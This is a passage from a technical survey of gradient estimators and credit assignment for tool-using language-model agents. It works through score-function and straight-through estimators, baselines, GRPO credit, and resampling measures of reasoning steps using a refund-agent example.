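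In the refund case with the pressing sentence present, the probability of a query that fetches the outdated policy is $p = 0.6$. Writing $p$ as a logistic function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, gives it a derivative of $p(1-p) = 0.24$ with respect to $\theta$. The outdated policy raises the refund probability by 0.7, so the true derivative of the refund rate is 0.24 × 0.7 = 0.168. The derivative of the log-probability is $M - p$, which equals 0.4 if the search fetched the outdated policy and −0.6 if it fetched the current one. A single run therefore gives the estimate $y(M-p)$.

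| Policy fetched | Decision | Chance | Estimate $y(M-p)$ | Estimate with a baseline of 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated | Refund | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.192 |
| Outdated | Escalate | 0.12 | 0 | −0.208 |
| Current | Refund | 0.04 | −0.6 | −0.288 |
| Current | Escalate | 0.36 | 0 | 0.312 |

The plain estimates average 0.48 × 0.4 − 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.168, as they should. But individual runs scatter widely around this value, with a standard deviation of 0.251, so a standard error of 0.01 takes about 630 runs. (The last column belongs to a remedy described below.)

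### Why the tools need no derivative

A real run has many sampled steps with tools in between. Schulman and colleagues cover this case with the stochastic computation graph, a diagram of a program in which some nodes compute a fixed function of their inputs and others draw a random sample. Schulman and colleagues proved that

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_c c\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_w \Bigl(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p(w \mid \mathrm{DEPS}_w)\Bigr)\hat Q_w + \sum_c \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\, c(\mathrm{DEPS}_c)\Bigr].$$

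Each $c$ is a cost, which for an agent is the outcome score. The first sum runs over every sampled step $w$ that $\theta$ influences with no other sample in between. $\mathrm{DEPS}_w$ is the set of inputs and earlier samples that determine the probabilities of $w$, and $\hat Q_w$ is the total of the recorded costs downstream of $w$. The second sum is ordinary backpropagation from each cost that $\theta$ influences through smooth operations alone.

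To compute this, a programmer builds a surrogate loss,

$$L = \sum_w \log p(w \mid \mathrm{DEPS}_w)\,\hat Q_w + \sum_c c(\mathrm{DEPS}_c),$$

treats each $\hat Q_w$ as a constant and backpropagates through $L$ as usual. For an agent with one final outcome, the first part of $L$ is just the log-probability of everything the agent wrote, multiplied by $y$. Software that can score a recorded transcript can therefore compute it. The difference is that the investigator now needs many fresh runs.

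The search engine and the payment service drop out because the probability of a trajectory is a product,

$$P(\tau) = \prod_k \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)\; P(o_k \mid s_k, a_k),$$

and the logarithm turns it into a sum. The terms for the tool results $o_k$ do not contain $\theta$, so their derivatives are zero, whatever code runs inside the tool. This is the mathematical reason for masking tool results in training. *Selective Rollout* (2026) adds a practical reason: without the mask, the gradient spikes when a tool returns something unexpected.

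The cancellation requires that $\theta$ affect the tool only through the text the agent samples. It fails, for example, if $\theta$ is the agent's weights and the search engine uses the same weights to represent documents. It also fails if $\theta$ is the customer's message and a fraud filter reads that message directly. In both cases the tool's term depends on $\theta$, so an estimate that omits it is biased.

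The theorem allows $\theta$ to be an input such as the message, which is the more useful choice for attribution. Suppose the pressing sentence could be turned up gradually from absent (0) to fully present (1), with every probability in the refund example changing linearly. At 1, the slope of the refund rate is 0.48, of which 0.28 comes from the query's log-probability and 0.20 from the decision's. The estimator therefore recovers the influence that ordinary gradients lose at the search. It also gives slopes for every word of the message from one set of runs, whereas testing phrases by removal takes new runs for each one. Removing the pressing sentence, however, lowers the refund rate by only 0.38, less than the slope at 1, because the slope shrinks as the sentence weakens.

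An investigator might try to correct for this with second derivatives, as some transcript methods do. The surrogate loss gives the wrong second derivatives because it treats the outcomes as constants. In a small example by Foerster and colleagues, where the outcome depends directly on the parameter, applying the surrogate loss twice gives −2 when the true second derivative is −4. Their replacement, DiCE, can be differentiated any number of times.

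### Noise in long runs

*The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) traces the estimator's noise to two sources. First, the gradient of a run's log-probability is a sum with one random term per token, so its variance grows with the run's length, as in a random walk. Second, the estimator multiplies every term by the final outcome, including the terms for tokens that had no effect on that outcome.

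Suppose the refund agent's parameter $\theta$ also shifts 1,000 other choices, such as how the agent words its greeting, each with the same 60% probability and none with any influence on the refund. The true derivative is still 0.168, but each irrelevant choice adds 0.52 × 0.24, or about 0.125, to the variance of a single-run estimate. The variance rises from 0.063 to about 125, so a standard error of 0.01 takes about 1.25 million runs instead of 630.

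Credit assignment is the problem of dividing an outcome among the actions that led to it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on the problem and cites one set of software-engineering runs that averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The survey at first says that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly a hundredth as large at 100 turns as at one turn. A later section rightly drops this rule, because the variance also depends on the baseline and on how the gradients of different actions vary together. The variance grows steadily with the 1,000 greeting choices because those choices are independent.

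Credit is also harder to estimate in longer chains when every step must succeed. *h1* (2025) derives a signal-to-noise ratio for this case (the squared mean of the gradient estimate over its variance) that is roughly the number of runs times the chance of completing the whole chain. With 50 steps that each succeed 90% of the time, the agent finishes about one run in 200, so it takes about 200 runs for the signal for an early step to be as large as the noise. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) points out that rare actions make this worse, because the gradient of a log-probability can become very large when the probability is small.

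### Ways to reduce the noise

The cheapest remedy is to subtract a number $b$, called a baseline, from the outcome. This leaves the average unchanged because probabilities sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a)] = b \sum_a \nabla_\theta p_\theta(a) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The only condition is that $b$ must not depend on what the agent samples at that step. In the refund case, the natural choice is the average refund rate, 0.52. It lowers the standard deviation from 0.251 to 0.182 and the number of runs needed from 630 to about 330. The gain comes from runs that end in a refund, because subtracting the baseline shrinks their estimates. The most common of these estimates falls from 0.4 to 0.192. Runs without a refund used to give estimates of exactly zero and now add some scatter, but less than the baseline removes from the refund runs.

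*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the expected reward as the baseline with the least variance, but this is not true in general. The older result that Li and colleagues start from weights each outcome $R$ by the squared length of that run's gradient $S$:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R\,\lVert S\rVert^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\lVert S\rVert^2]}.$$

For the refund agent, this gives 0.0912/0.24 = 0.38, which is lower than 0.52 because runs that fetch the current policy have larger gradients and rarely end in a refund. With this baseline, about 283 runs are enough. Li and colleagues compute a separate baseline for each token position, using the gradient accumulated up to that point, and approximate the gradient's size from the model's output probabilities to avoid extra backward passes. In their training experiments, four runs per prompt with this method performed as well as 32 with existing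 methods.

Another remedy is to credit a step only with rewards that come after it, as the theorem's $\hat Q_w$ already does. This helps when rewards arrive throughout a run. Dauncey and Wattenhofer (2026), in *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to choose where to divide text into tokens, with a reward at every following byte. Plain REINFORCE was too noisy to learn efficiently, so they subtracted a prediction made by the model's early layers, discounted rewards by 1% per byte of distance and centered the results across the batch. The discount introduces a small bias, but at 100 million parameters the method outperformed earlier ones based on straight-through gradients. Crediting only later rewards doesn't help an agent whose only reward comes at the end, because there are no earlier rewards to drop.

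Such an agent benefits more from estimates of the expected outcome partway through a run. VinePPO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, samples several continuations from an intermediate point and averages their outcomes. In the refund case, continuations from just after the search would show refund rates of 0.8 with the outdated policy and 0.1 with the current one. If we use these rates in place of the single outcome, with the baseline of 0.38, every run gives exactly 0.168, which removes the noise. But the two rates already show the investigator how much the fetched document matters, so the estimator only converts their difference into a slope. The extra continuations also use a lot of resources for agents, since each may have to restart a browser or a container. Many training methods therefore use a critic, a second model that predicts the outcome from the history so far. A critic takes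 fewer resources to query, but its errors are harder to notice.

Counterfactual methods estimate what would have happened without a step. *TrajEvolve* (2026) removes one action from a successful run, replays the remaining actions and calls the step necessary if the task now fails. In one run of ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, an agent had to put a clean knife on a side table but first spent four actions searching two unrelated drawers. Those actions were redundant, but a reward based on success alone would have credited them along with the rest. The test keeps the later actions fixed, so it cannot show what the agent would have done instead. It also doesn't apply to failed runs, for which *TrajEvolve* trains a separate model to find the first mistake.

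Hindsight methods such as HCAPO avoid the replay by asking a language model to review the finished run and imagine alternatives. Zhang classifies the resulting scores as relative to that model, and accepts them as causal only if someone checks them against runs restarted from the same state or can justify strong assumptions about the recorded data. An example in the survey shows why a transcript alone cannot establish an action's effect. A hidden coin determines the agent's action, and the recorded run always succeeds. Two different worlds fit these records, but the action raises the average success rate by one half in one world and lowers it by one half in the other.

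### How agents are trained now

Most agent training uses a coarser method than any of these. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) calls GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) the predominant algorithm in recent work. GRPO runs the agent several times on the same task and uses the group's average outcome as the baseline. A run's advantage is its outcome minus this average, and most versions also rescale it by the spread within the group. Every token in the run gets the same advantage, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes for its own training system. For example, if the goal were a refund, the greeting in a successful run would get as much credit as the search query.

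*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) shows how this can make an agent worse at using tools. If an agent makes a correct call but reasons badly from the result, the wrong answer lowers the credit on the call too. Within a group of runs on one prompt, the total credit on tool-call tokens is negative exactly when the incorrect runs contain more of those tokens per turn than the correct ones, even if most runs are correct. Agents often call a tool again after an error, so incorrect runs tend to be longer and contain more calls. Averaging over all tokens then gives these longer runs extra weight, which turned positive tool credit negative in 73.6% of batches. During training, the share of calls that executed successfully fell, and accuracy eventually dropped below that of a model trained without tools. The paper raises the credit on tool calls whenever their average credit is negative. Combined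 with two other changes, this improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model's mean accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 4.61 percentage points.

Finer credit often helps, especially on long tasks. In ALFWorld, *AgentOPSD* (2026) found that under GRPO, success fell by 2.91 percentage points for each additional turn a task required, compared with 0.54 points with credit for individual turns. Step scores also provide information when all eight runs in a group fail. GRPO provides none in that case, because every reward equals the group average and every advantage is zero. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) used a separate model to score the steps in nine such groups. Actions that reached a new place or handled an object made up 21% of all steps but 93% of the top-scoring 10%.

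The evidence is mixed on whether the credit has to land on the right steps. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shuffled its importance scores among the steps of each run, and success in ALFWorld dropped from 96.88% to 88.54%. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) found no benefit from targeting on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, where its credit signal measured progress by changes to the database. In 98% of runs, all the credit went to one turn, the final write. Success required five to eight tool calls, but the lookups that supplied the order and product numbers received no credit. Moving the credit to a random turn made little difference, while spreading it evenly over the run worked much better.

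These results are compatible if accurate placement helps only when the signal covers most of the steps that matter. They also show that spreading credit evenly across steps can train an agent well, so a credit scheme can work without identifying any particular step as important. The training evidence varies in quality. Of the 42 papers that Zhang audited in full, 39 tested what their credit method contributed, but only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget in their comparisons, and 21 reported no measure of uncertainty.

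### Slopes, runs and causes

The estimator's average, 0.168, measures how the refund rate responds to a small change in the agent's tendency to write a certain query. If the agent already wrote that query 99% of the time, the derivative would be 0.0099 × 0.7, or about 0.007. The outdated policy would still raise the refund probability by 0.7 whenever the search returned it, so a small average doesn't mean the policy has a small effect. Ordinary gradients have the same saturation problem, and sampling more runs doesn't help, because 0.007 is the correct derivative.

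A single run's contribution is even less informative. With the baseline of 0.52, the recorded run, in which the agent read the outdated policy and paid the refund, contributes 0.192. A run in which the agent read the current policy and escalated contributes 0.312, although it contains neither the refund nor the suspect document. The average is correct only if it includes both contributions, but neither measures what caused the refund in the recorded run.

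Many training methods give each step its own advantage, but these numbers are not a reliable way to compare steps within a run because they depend on the choice of baseline, which may vary with the history before each step. Suppose the critic predicts the true refund rates in the recorded run, 0.52 before the query and 0.8 once the agent has read the outdated policy. The query then gets 1 − 0.52 = 0.48 and the decision gets 1 − 0.8 = 0.20, so the query appears more important. A poorly trained critic might instead predict 0.3 after the outdated policy, which raises the decision's advantage to 0.70 and makes the decision appear more important. The expected gradient is the same with either critic, so developers could train with either and see only a difference in noise. Haiyue Zhang (2026), who audits credit scores in ALFWorld in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, also points out that useful learning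 does not require the scores to rank the steps correctly. To rank the query against the decision, an investigator first needs the true refund rate at each point in the run, which means restarting the agent there repeatedly and counting the refunds.

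## When do straight-through gradients give the right answer?

Restarting an agent many times is slow, and even the score-function estimator needs hundreds of runs to estimate one slope. The straight-through estimator needs one run and one backward pass because it treats the sampler as if it had a derivative. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons* (2013) proposed it for networks whose units switch between 0 and 1. The forward pass uses the real switches, and backpropagation ignores their derivatives. In *Bias-Variance Tradeoffs in Single-Sample Binary Gradient Estimators*, Shekhovtsov (2021) writes that the method is popular because it is simple and efficient, especially in deep networks where unbiased estimators are impractical.

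Straight-through gradients give the exact answer for some systems and a badly wrong one for others, depending on how the rest of the run would respond to an input that never occurs, such as a context that is 60% one policy and 40% another.

### A real sample forward, a smooth one backward

In the refund case with the pressing sentence present, the outdated policy (M=1) has probability $p = 0.6$, and $dp/d\theta = 0.24$ as before. The estimator replaces $M$ with

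$$M_{\mathrm{ST}} = M + p - \mathrm{sg}(p),$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop gradient", returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. In the forward pass the last two terms cancel, so the agent reads a real policy. In the backward pass only the middle term has a derivative. If $f(M)$ is the probability of a refund at the agent's final decision, one run gives the estimate

$$\hat g = f'(M)\,\frac{dp}{d\theta} = 0.24\, f'(M).$$

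The trouble is $f'(M)$, the slope of the refund probability as $M$ moves away from 0 or 1. Real runs determine only that $f(0) = 0.1$ and $f(1) = 0.8$, and many curves pass through those two points. The true derivative is 0.24 × 0.7 = 0.168 for all of them, since the agent never reads anything in between. The estimates differ widely. (The ReinMax column belongs to a correction described below.)

| Refund probability | Slope at M=0 | Slope at M=1 | Straight-through average | ReinMax average | True derivative |
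|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 + 0.7M$ | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| $0.1 + 0.7M^3$ | 0 | 2.1 | 0.302 | 0.252 | 0.168 |
| Jumps from 0.1 to 0.8 at M=0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.168 |

With the straight line, every run gives exactly 0.168. With the cube, runs that fetch the outdated policy give 0.24 × 2.1 = 0.504 and the others give 0, so the average is 0.6 × 0.504 = 0.302, almost twice the true value. With the jump, every run gives 0, so an investigator would wrongly conclude that the fetched policy had no influence, and more runs would make that conclusion look more certain.

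With only two policies, there is little reason to take this risk, because an investigator can put each one in the context and read off the difference of 0.7. The estimator is more attractive when there are many options, such as a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, write the sample as a vector $D$ with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The exact gradient requires a separate evaluation of $f$ for every option, whereas the straight-through estimate,

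$$\hat g = \frac{\partial f(D)}{\partial D}\,\bigl(\mathrm{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^{\mathsf T}\bigr),$$

requires only one. Here $\pi$ is the vector of probabilities, and the matrix in brackets is the derivative of the softmax.

### What the temperature does

The Gumbel-softmax version keeps Gumbel-max sampling in the forward pass, where noise $G_i$ is the amount added to logit $\ell_i$. In the backward pass, a softmax replaces the choice of the largest sum:

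$$s_i = \frac{e^{(\ell_i + G_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\ell_j + G_j)/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ affects only this stand-in and is separate from the agent's sampling temperature. When $\tau$ is low, nearly all the weight in $s$ is on the sampled option, and as $\tau$ rises, $s$ spreads toward an even mixture.

In the straight-line refund case, as usual, lowering the temperature reduces bias but adds noise. At $\tau = 1$, the estimates average 0.115, well below the true 0.168, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. At $\tau = 0.1$, they average 0.167, but the standard deviation is about 0.41, and at $\tau = 0.01$ it is about 1.4. A score-function estimator that uses the same refund probabilities has a standard deviation of about 0.19, so in this small case the low-temperature estimates are noisier than those from the method they were meant to improve on. The noise grows because, at low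 temperature, the softmax responds to $\theta$ only when the two noisy scores are nearly tied, so most runs give a gradient near zero and a few give a very large one.

*Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) introduces Gumbel-Rao, an estimator that reduces this noise. It keeps the sampled option, redraws the Gumbel noise several times from the values that would have led to that option, and averages the resulting gradients. Wang and Bui estimate that it takes about three times as much computation as the other estimators. *Cold Analysis of Rao-Blackwellized Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2023) found that, as the temperature goes to zero, Gumbel-Rao approaches a simple formula that needs no redrawing.

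For the cube, the estimator gives the wrong answer even at a very low temperature with enough runs to average out the noise. Near-ties resolve to M=0 and M=1 equally often, so as $\tau$ goes to zero the estimator weights the slopes at those two points equally, and its average approaches 0.24 × (0 + 2.1)/2 = 0.252.

In an appendix to *Soft-Di[M]O*, a paper on image generators, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion. They argue that using the hard sample in the forward pass and the soft one in the backward pass leaves a bias that persists as $\tau \to 0$ unless the model is certain of its choice. They only sketch the proof, and their claim is too broad, because in the straight-line case the bias vanishes even when the model is uncertain. But the cube shows that the bias does not always vanish.

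Vilar and Saiz (2026), in *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization*, take the opposite view and call low-temperature estimates "effectively unbiased". They simulate chemical reactions one event at a time and use these gradients to recover the reaction rates, with an error of 0.09% in their simplest test. This impressive fit is only weak evidence that the gradients are the right size, because training minimizes the squared gap between simulated and target averages. The gradient of a squared gap is proportional to the gap, so it is zero when the averages match, even if the estimated slope is wrong by a factor of two.

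### ReinMax and its 2026 successors

What the investigator wants is the difference $f(1) - f(0)$, which equals the area under the slope:

$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(x)\,dx.$$

Wang and Bui use this picture to explain both the straight-through estimator and ReinMax, a correction from 2023. The straight-through estimator approximates the area with a rectangle, whose height is the slope at whichever end the run happened to land on. ReinMax uses the trapezoid rule,

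$$f(1) - f(0) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(f'(0) + f'(1)\bigr),$$

which is exact for quadratic functions as well as straight lines. For the cube, it reduces the average estimate from 0.302 to 0.252. For the jump it still gives 0, because both slopes are zero.

ReinMax does this without evaluating both options. It weights the observed slope according to which option the run sampled, so that the average over runs is correct. This adds noise: in the straight-line case, ReinMax gives 0.14 when the search fetches the outdated policy and 0.21 when it fetches the current one, while the plain estimator gives 0.168 every time. Wang and Bui measured the same effect in a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code (here a discrete one) and reconstructs the image from it. The standard deviation was 7.40 for ReinMax and 2.73 for the straight-through estimator.

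ReinMax-Rao and ReinMax-CV are two proposed methods for reducing the variance of ReinMax. ReinMax-Rao replaces the noisy part of the formula with a Gumbel-Rao estimate, which lowers the variance but adds bias. ReinMax-CV subtracts a control variate, a quantity correlated with the estimate, and adds back its average. In theory this leaves the bias of ReinMax unchanged, but the implementation skips part of a derivative, and the measured bias falls between those of ReinMax and ReinMax-Rao. The practical gains over ReinMax are small. On the smallest autoencoder, the test loss was 137.0 with the straight-through estimator, 127.3 with ReinMax and 126.6 with either new method.

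Wang and Bui also looked for a more accurate rule by varying the weights on the two slopes, but equal weights gave about the best training. Simpson's rule, which adds the slope at the midpoint, would give exactly 0.168 for the cube, but it requires running the network on an input halfway between two options. Wang and Bui object that $f$ should in principle receive only real options. Hooper and Shekhovtsov note in *Generalized and Optimal Straight-Through Estimators* that the existing estimators come from different ad hoc principles. They define one family that includes many of these estimators and look for the members with the least variance under explicit limits on bias.

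### Accuracy where the gradient is known

Wang and Bui could compute exact gradients for their smallest autoencoder, and ReinMax's estimates came closest to them. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two gradients, so an estimate exactly twice the true gradient would get a perfect score. This is reasonable for training, since a smaller learning rate corrects for gradients that are uniformly too large, but attribution also depends on their size, and a high cosine similarity doesn't establish whether an influence is 0.17 or 0.34.

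*Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) provides a more demanding test. The agents in these models are simulated individuals that follow simple rules, not language models. The first example is a random walk that moves up with probability $p$ and down otherwise, so the derivative of its average position after $t$ steps with respect to $p$ is exactly $2t$. Gumbel-softmax estimates at temperature $\tau = 0.1$ were correct on average but varied widely. Those at $\tau = 1$ varied little, but their error grew with each step, and $\tau = 0.5$ was a good compromise. Even this linear problem required the right temperature, and Quera-Bofarull and colleagues could check their choice only because they knew the exact derivative.

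They then simulated an epidemic among 2,000 people, using finite differences over many simulations as the reference. When everyone could infect everyone else, all the estimators did well, because individual infections averaged out and the epidemic behaved almost like a smooth equation. When each person had contact with only about 0.5% of the population, the straight-through gradients grew orders of magnitude too large, while the Gumbel-softmax gradients shrank toward zero. Only an unbiased method from Arya and colleagues stayed close to the reference throughout, but it took ten times as much computation.

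That method computes how likely a small change in a parameter is to flip a random choice, then follows the program with the choice flipped. In the refund case, it would use the refund probability under the *other* policy, 0.1 or 0.8, so the shape of the curve between the two policies would not matter. A language-model agent resembles the sparse epidemic more than the dense one, because a single query can send the run down a different path and there aren't many other queries to average out its effect.

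In a third simulation, individuals search a grid for sugar, and each can see a certain distance. Seeing further might lead an individual to a different place, with different surroundings. The gradients of Quera-Bofarull and colleagues omit this indirect effect because they cannot pass through the lookup that determines what the individual sees. The researchers expect such effects to be small in their model. The same omission would also affect agents. In the refund agent, it would leave out the effect of a different query fetching a different policy, which is most of what the investigator wants to measure.

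Quera-Bofarull and colleagues also use gradients to explain their simulations, which is the closest any of these works comes to attribution. Differentiating one run shows how strongly each parameter affects the result and when. In a model of how firms form, for example, the influence of people's initial effort fades to zero, so the simulated economy eventually stops depending on where it started. The other evidence comes from training autoencoders on handwritten digits, training image generators and fitting reaction rates. None of these studies tests whether a straight-through gradient can find the step that mattered in a language-model agent's run. Vilar and Saiz say that optimization needs only a useful direction of descent, not an unbiased gradient. Explanation needs more, because wrongly estimating an influence as zero sends the investigator to the wrong step.

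### Mixed tokens and mixed documents

A language model can at least accept a mixture of tokens, because it works on their embeddings, which have a well-defined average. If token $i$ has probability $p_i$ and embedding $e_i$, the mixed input is

$$\tilde e = \sum_i p_i\, e_i.$$

*SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that reason in such mixtures instead of words, a technique called soft thinking. It can outperform ordinary written reasoning without further training if some randomness is added. Otherwise, models can fall into a "greedy feedback loop" that suppresses alternative lines of reasoning. This is a bad sign for attribution, because if a model given a 60/40 mixture mostly follows the heavier token, its response resembles the jump in the table, for which the straight-through estimate is zero.

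Credit is also ambiguous because a vocabulary has far more tokens than an embedding has dimensions, so different mixtures of tokens can produce the same vector. Zheng and colleagues identify this as a weakness of an earlier training method, which added noise directly to the mixed vectors. Researchers using it couldn't tell which token's probability deserved the credit, and average accuracy fell severely. Adding Gumbel noise to the token probabilities instead keeps the mixtures close to real tokens. Models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters trained this way outperformed those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 0.13 percentage points.

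Zhu and colleagues give a bound on the error when mixtures replace samples in the forward pass too:

$$\bigl|f(\tilde e) - \mathbb{E}[f(e_j)]\bigr| \le \tfrac{L}{2}\,\lVert\Sigma\rVert,$$

where $L$ limits the curvature of $f$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the embeddings. The error is small when one token has nearly all the probability. Their image generators are in that position, and pictures decoded from mixtures looked nearly identical to pictures decoded from samples. When they made the mixtures more diffuse, training became less stable and the results got worse. They also expect language to be less forgiving than images, since a slightly wrong image token still gives a similar picture, whereas a wrong word can ruin a sentence.

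The refund agent's 60/40 choice is far from certain, so the bound guarantees little. If the refund probability rises with the cube of the outdated policy's share of the context, a 60% share gives a probability of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6³ = 0.25, but the real agent issues a refund in 52% of runs.

Whole documents are harder to average than tokens, because two policies of different lengths don't line up word by word. A better option is to run the model once on each document and average the predictions. Gong and colleagues start from an objective of this kind, which weights each candidate document's prediction by its retrieval probability. In the refund case, this average is the true refund rate, 0.52. Its derivative is exactly 0.168, because the average is linear in the weights.

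Averaging predictions requires a forward pass for every candidate. Gong and colleagues note that "soft" versions of top-$k$ selection, which replace the hard cutoff with smooth weights, typically need this too, or else let more than $k$ items through. Their own method samples a set of $k$ documents and adds a score-function term, scaled by $\lambda$, to the ordinary gradient. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces noise but adds bias, and they got the best results with values between 0 and 1. Averaging also works only up to the agent's next sampled step. After that, each document leads to its own continuation, and the investigator has to run them all.

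If the search engine always returns the highest-scoring document, there is no retrieval probability to differentiate, so the investigator has to invent one by choosing a softmax temperature. In the earlier example, the outdated policy scored 0.71 and the current one 0.70. At a temperature of 0.01, the softmax gives the outdated policy a weight of 0.73, and the slope of the refund probability with respect to that policy's score is about 13.8. At a temperature of 0.1, the weight is 0.52 and the slope is about 1.7. The real slope at these scores is zero, and the two estimates differ eightfold only because of the chosen temperature.

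### Tools and their differentiable stand-ins

The straight-through estimator supplies a derivative for the sampler, but it needs every step after the sampler to have its own derivative, and most tools don't have one. A shell cannot run 60% of one command and 40% of another. A payment service might accept half the amount, but paying half a refund is a different action from paying a full refund half the time. The score-function estimator does not need derivatives for the steps after the sampler.

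One could instead train a neural network to imitate the tool, using recorded requests and responses. The forward pass would call the real tool, and the backward pass would use the network's derivative. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues do something similar by hand, replacing yes-or-no thresholds in their simulations with smooth curves in the backward pass only. They had to choose the steepness of the curves carefully. If a curve is too steep, gradients explode near the threshold and vanish away from it. If it is too shallow, gradients are weak everywhere.

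A learned stand-in has the same weakness, even when it predicts well. The three curves in the table above could all be stand-ins for the same system, since each reproduces the recorded refund rates of 0.1 and 0.8 exactly, yet their straight-through gradients are 0.168, 0.302 and 0. Testing a stand-in on new requests checks its values only at real inputs, but the gradient also depends on its values between those inputs, where the tool has no output to compare them with. The stand-in's gradient therefore describes the tool only if it happens to match the effect of a real change of request.

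If the stand-in also replaces the tool in the forward pass, the agent reacts to imitated responses, which adds another error. Vilar and Saiz avoid soft simulation for this reason, warning of a "simulation-reality mismatch" in which the optimized model no longer represents the system under study. An investigator can check a stand-in by sending the changed request to a test copy of the real tool and letting the agent continue from the response. But this check measures the effect of the change directly, so the gradient is useful mainly for deciding which of many possible changes to try first.

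## How does resampling measure what a reasoning step did?

A direct way to measure a step's effect is to have the agent take the step again and see what follows. Agents usually reason in writing before they act, and a model can rewrite a sentence of its reasoning without sending a payment or querying a database. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) uses this kind of resampling to define a measure called counterfactual importance. Computing it requires only a way to make the model continue a partly written text, without gradients or access to the model's weights, but it takes a great many continuations.

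### Redrawing a sentence

Suppose the reasoning consists of sentences $S_1, \dots, S_M$ and ends in an outcome $A$. To test $S_i$, the investigator cuts the text just before it and lets the model continue, typically 100 times. Each continuation opens with a new sentence $T_i$ and runs to its own outcome. Another 100 continuations start just after $S_i$ and therefore keep it. Some of the new sentences merely repeat $S_i$ in other words. Those runs don't show what happens without it, so the investigator discards them and compares the outcomes of the rest with the outcomes of the runs that kept $S_i$:

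$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\bigr].$$

Here $A'_{S_i}$ is the outcome after a redraw, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P\|Q] = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$ is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different.

We can treat the search query in the refund case as the step if we can rerun the search. Continuations from just before the query end in a refund 52% of the time, and those from just after it 80%, a divergence of 0.20. But 60% of the redrawn queries fetch the outdated policy again. If we discard those, the first rate falls from 52% to 10%, and the divergence rises to 1.15.

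The customer's message distorts a comparison of old transcripts but not this one, because here all the continuations share the same history up to the cut and only chance decides which sentence comes next.

The divergence has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a sentence made the refund more or less likely. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a signed measure called the advantage, which is the average outcome after a step minus the average before it. In the recorded run, the query has an advantage of 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28 and the decision has 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. These advantages add up to the whole rise from 0.52 to 1, whereas KL scores don't add up this way.

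Like a score-function estimate, the advantage is small for any step the agent would nearly always take, because it doesn't filter out repeats. If the agent wrote this query 99% of the time, the filtered comparison would still be 0.8 against 0.1, but it would be based on about one continuation in 100. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten continuations pass the filter.

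### From forking tokens to thought anchors

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) applied an earlier form of the method to single tokens in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They took answers from GPT-3.5, substituted each probable alternative at every token, and sampled a batch of continuations after each substitution. They found "forking tokens", where a different choice leads to a different answer. For one question, the correct name was the most likely answer until token 34, when the distribution abruptly concentrated on a wrong name. Some forking tokens were punctuation marks or spaces, which a reader would be unlikely to recognize as decisions.

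Resampling at every token is impractical for reasoning models because their responses are so long. The responses that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences. Even resampling only at each sentence, with 100 continuations each time, takes about 14,400 continuations per response. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and ten math problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect response to each. Sentences that made a plan or managed uncertainty, for example by rechecking something, had the highest counterfactual importance, while those that recalled facts or carried out calculations had less.

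Earlier studies often interrupted the model and forced it to answer immediately. Calculations matter most by that measure, because the answer tends to change when the numbers appear. But a calculation may follow almost automatically from an earlier plan. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four bits to get 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three bits. The chance of a correct final answer declined through sentence 12, then jumped at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. The conversion led it to 19, the right answer. Forcing an immediate answer misses the importance of sentence 13, because the model has not yet done the arithmetic for the conversion.

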